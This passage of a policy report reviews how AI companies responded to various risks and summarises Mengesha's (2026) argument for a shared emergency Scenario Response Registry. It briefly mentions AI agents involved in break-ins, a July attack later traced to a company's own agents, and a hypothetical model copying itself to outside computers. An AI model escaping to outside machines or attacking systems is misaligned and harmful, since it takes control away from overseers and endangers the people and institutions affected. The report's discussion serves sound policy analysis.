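| Biological misuse | Proactive | Safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, before any known attack; Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to weapons | Blocking someone who is already trying is partly a reaction |
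| Cyberattack | Mixed | Mythos held back and Glasswing launched before most attackers had such tools; agents restrained after break-ins | Criminals were already using AI in attacks, so even Glasswing was partly a response |
| Loss of control | Mixed | GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled after tests; the 14-day wait; OpenAI's training pause after an incident | The incidents were minor harm to some and near misses to others |
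| Harm to chatbot users | Reactive | An update withdrawn after release; lawsuits and liability laws after deaths | A new liability law may also make companies careful in advance |
| Job loss | Non-reactive | Research, but few measures | Existing unemployment benefits were not designed for AI but would still help |
| Copyright | Reactive | Training first, then lawsuits and a $1.5 billion settlement | Companies that believed training was legal may not have seen a risk |

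AI companies act earliest on risks where a single failure could kill enormous numbers of people, even when the evidence for other harms is stronger. Chatbots have already contributed to deaths, according to families who sued, while a biological attack with AI's help remains a forecast. Self-interest may also matter, because a company can filter questions about viruses without losing many customers but might lose a lot of them if its chatbot discouraged attachment. Job losses are even harder for developers to prevent, because much of what they sell is AI that does the work of paid employees.

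### No shared plan for a crisis

Almost all of these measures are preventive. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that companies have planned much less for how they would respond together if prevention failed. Each framework specifies when one company should test its own models and when it should hold them back, but none assigns roles for an emergency involving a company, a cloud provider, a hospital and a government agency.

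Mengesha describes three scenarios that existing frameworks don't cover. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses. A model might copy itself to outside computers but then fail to improve itself, so that nobody could tell how dangerous it was. Long use of chatbots might gradually harm a vulnerable group. In such cases, the people in charge would have their most important conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others were likely to respond.

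The July attack was a mild example. If the developers had agreed in advance to search their records as soon as anyone reported an attack by unidentified agents, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents days earlier.

Companies have little reason to fix this on their own. A company that prepares has to pay for it and commit to decisions it would rather leave open, while everyone shares the benefits. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who had to contribute money to avoid a disaster stopped cooperating when they didn't know how much would be enough, even though they understood the stakes. AI developers have the same difficulty because they disagree about where the dangerous thresholds are.

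Older fields have partial solutions. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard classifications for nuclear incidents, so nobody has to negotiate terms during an accident. These arrangements took decades to develop, partly through emergencies. Mengesha thinks AI is developing too fast, and its failures could be too severe, for governments to learn the same way.

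As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a set of emergency scenarios. Companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what money and staff they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans to find gaps and contradictions. For a scenario in which stolen model weights were spreading, for example, the authority might discover that every company expected the cloud providers to shut down the copies, while the providers planned to wait for a court order. Lessons from drills and real incidents would improve the scenarios.

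A company could file a plan it did not intend to follow. To discourage this, Mengesha suggests that companies put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. Mengesha also suggests giving companies with good plans easier access to public contracts or computing power. Some plans would need to keep details secret because an attacker could use them. The registry also depends on someone noticing the emergency and connecting it with a scenario, which was the slowest part in July.

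Parts of Mengesha's account are already out of date. It credits the frameworks with firm promises to halt when safeguards are missing, but Anthropic has since dropped its promise. This makes the gap in emergency planning more serious, because a company that no longer promises to stop is more likely to need a plan for when something goes wrong. The hotline with China and the incident reports in state law would help spread news of an emergency, but they don't settle in advance how anyone should respond.
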